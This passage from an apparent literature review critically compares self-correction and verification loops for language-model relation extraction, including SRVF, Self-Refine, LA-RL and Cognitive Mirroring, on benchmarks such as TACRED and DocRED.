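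The methods had unequal access to labels, though no reviewer raised this objection. Self-Refine uses labelled sentences only as demonstrations, while SRVF's supervisor is trained on the whole pool. Self-Refine's poor score is evidence against prompting a 2023 model to check itself in this way, but it is little evidence of how well a written critique would work if it came from a verifier trained on the same data as SRVF's.

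The main table also seems to contain a copying error. On 50-shot TACRED, Self-Consistency scores 25.42 and GRACE 26.46 with both random and SimCSE demonstrations, and two exact matches in the same setting would be a very unlikely coincidence. The SimCSE entries look wrong because they put both methods well below the uncorrected model's 27.81. In the other TACRED settings, Self-Consistency gained about a point and GRACE roughly matched the uncorrected model or beat it. Scores in line with those settings would raise the SimCSE averages by about 0.3 points for Self-Consistency and 0.15 for GRACE. SRVF leads both by six points, so the mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

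Errors in the benchmark labels are a larger concern for TACRED. *Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one group of researchers corrected errors in TACRED's development and test sets but left the training set unchanged. Re-TACRED is a rebuilt version of all three sets, with six relations removed and four added. A loop tested on the original TACRED can lose points for a correct repair or gain them by reproducing an annotator's mistake. Such errors cannot explain all of SRVF's gain, which averaged 3.90 points on TACRED and 2.93 on Re-TACRED with the task-trained encoder.

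### Loops that came later

Recent loops for relation extraction mostly use the language model itself, or fixed rules, to find errors. *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Assi, Karabadji and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that only filters extracted relations. One prompt extracts relations from a biomedical abstract, and a second checks whether the text explicitly supports each one. If a text says that metformin is not recommended for certain patients and the model extracts "metformin treats patients", the critic marks the relation as negated and the system deletes it.

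With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the critic raised precision, the share of extracted relations that are correct, from 33.1% to 74.1% on 75 abstracts. But the published rates imply that it cut correct relations from 47 to 20 and wrong ones from 95 to 7. The abstracts contain roughly 630 relations, so micro-F1 would have fallen by about half, from 12% to 6%. With Llama-3.2, precision rose from 13.0% to 18.2% and micro-F1 from 10.9% to 11.4%. Deleting errors suits someone who wants few false entries in a database, but it cannot recover relations that the model missed.

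*LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to extract relations, label any errors with one of six types, and then write a corrected version, all within one response. In one example from a scientific paper, the first extraction includes the task that three systems perform but omits that the researchers evaluated them on the Yelp dataset. The model labels this "missing relation" and adds the three missing facts.

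To teach this, You and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare wrong extractions from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with the answer key and label the errors. They trained the Qwen model first on those examples, then with reinforcement learning. The reward at first depended only on the final extraction, and later also on the first. The table gives relation F1 on SciER, a benchmark of research papers, and on papers outside its usual range.

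| Training | SciER | Outside papers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 59.58 | 36.81 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with free-form reflection | 62.72 | 56.20 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with error labels but no full diagnosis | 64.30 | 55.78 |
| LA-RL | 66.26 | 56.68 |

On SciER, more structured reflection did better. On the outside papers, free-form reflection accounted for 19.39 of the 19.87 points gained, so naming the error added almost nothing there. The study does not show how much the second pass corrects. It reports only final scores, not the score of the first extraction in the same response, and it has no comparison model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without reflection. A model rewarded for a good first extraction may simply have learned to extract better.

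LA-RL also addresses errors that cannot occur in SRVF's sentence-level task, where the benchmark supplies both entities and the model chooses one label. Two of these, missing relations and wrong entity boundaries, made up 36.9% and 12.9% of the errors on SciER. Confusion between two relations for a correctly identified pair, the only type of error SRVF was built to address, accounted for at least 18.9%.

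The largest reported gains come from a document-level loop that requires no training. In *Cognitive Mirroring for DocRE* (2025), Han, Wang and colleagues check the extracted relations in two ways. The model turns the relations back into a paragraph and compares it with the original document to find what is missing. A program then applies logical rules. For example, if the relations include both that SpaceX developed a spacecraft and that the spacecraft developed SpaceX, the model has to keep only one. After two rounds, GPT-4o's micro-F1 rose from 46.41 to 69.58 on DocRED and from 40.02 to 64.79 on the development set of Re-DocRED.

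However, the correction prompts give the model information that the first prompt lacks. The first prompt contains solved examples, the document and the name of one relation. The later prompts add a list of the document's entities with their types, and descriptions of the relations. A system scores only if it names the entities correctly, so that list could produce a large gain even without the feedback. Llama-3-8B rose from 9.40 to 53.86 on DocRED, which suggests that the gain came more from a very poor first prompt than from an ability to repair mistakes. Han and colleagues say their design avoids the weak first prompts that Huang and colleagues criticised, but a fair test would put the entity list in the first prompt too.

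The loop also needs more resources than the paper suggests. On DocRED, it beat a method that combines five separate extractions by 2.11 points, and the paper describes the loop as needing fewer resources. But by the paper's count, one extraction of all 998 documents uses 3.3 million tokens, so five would use about 16.7 million, while the loop's first extraction and two rounds of correction use 22.4 million. On Re-DocRED, the loop's lead was more than 21 points, which extra tokens are unlikely to explain.

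Sun lists Cognitive Mirroring among the methods whose developers did not check whether the reference labels were missing any relations. Its gain on Re-DocRED, which uses revised labels, is somewhat reassuring, because Self-Refine's advantage in Sun's experiments became a loss under those labels. Han and colleagues based their main results on a single run, and performance peaked after two or three rounds.

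*Learning Wisdom from Errors* (2025) uses past mistakes to teach models that learn new relations over time. A language model explains in one sentence why a predicted relation was wrong and in another why the correct one applies. It would be easy to test whether adding such an explanation to SRVF's retry prompts helps.

No published test of SRVF appears to use a model from 2025 or 2026. The newest models Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, date from late 2024, and the versions they used have at most three billion parameters. Neither LA-RL nor Cognitive Mirroring uses SRVF as a baseline.
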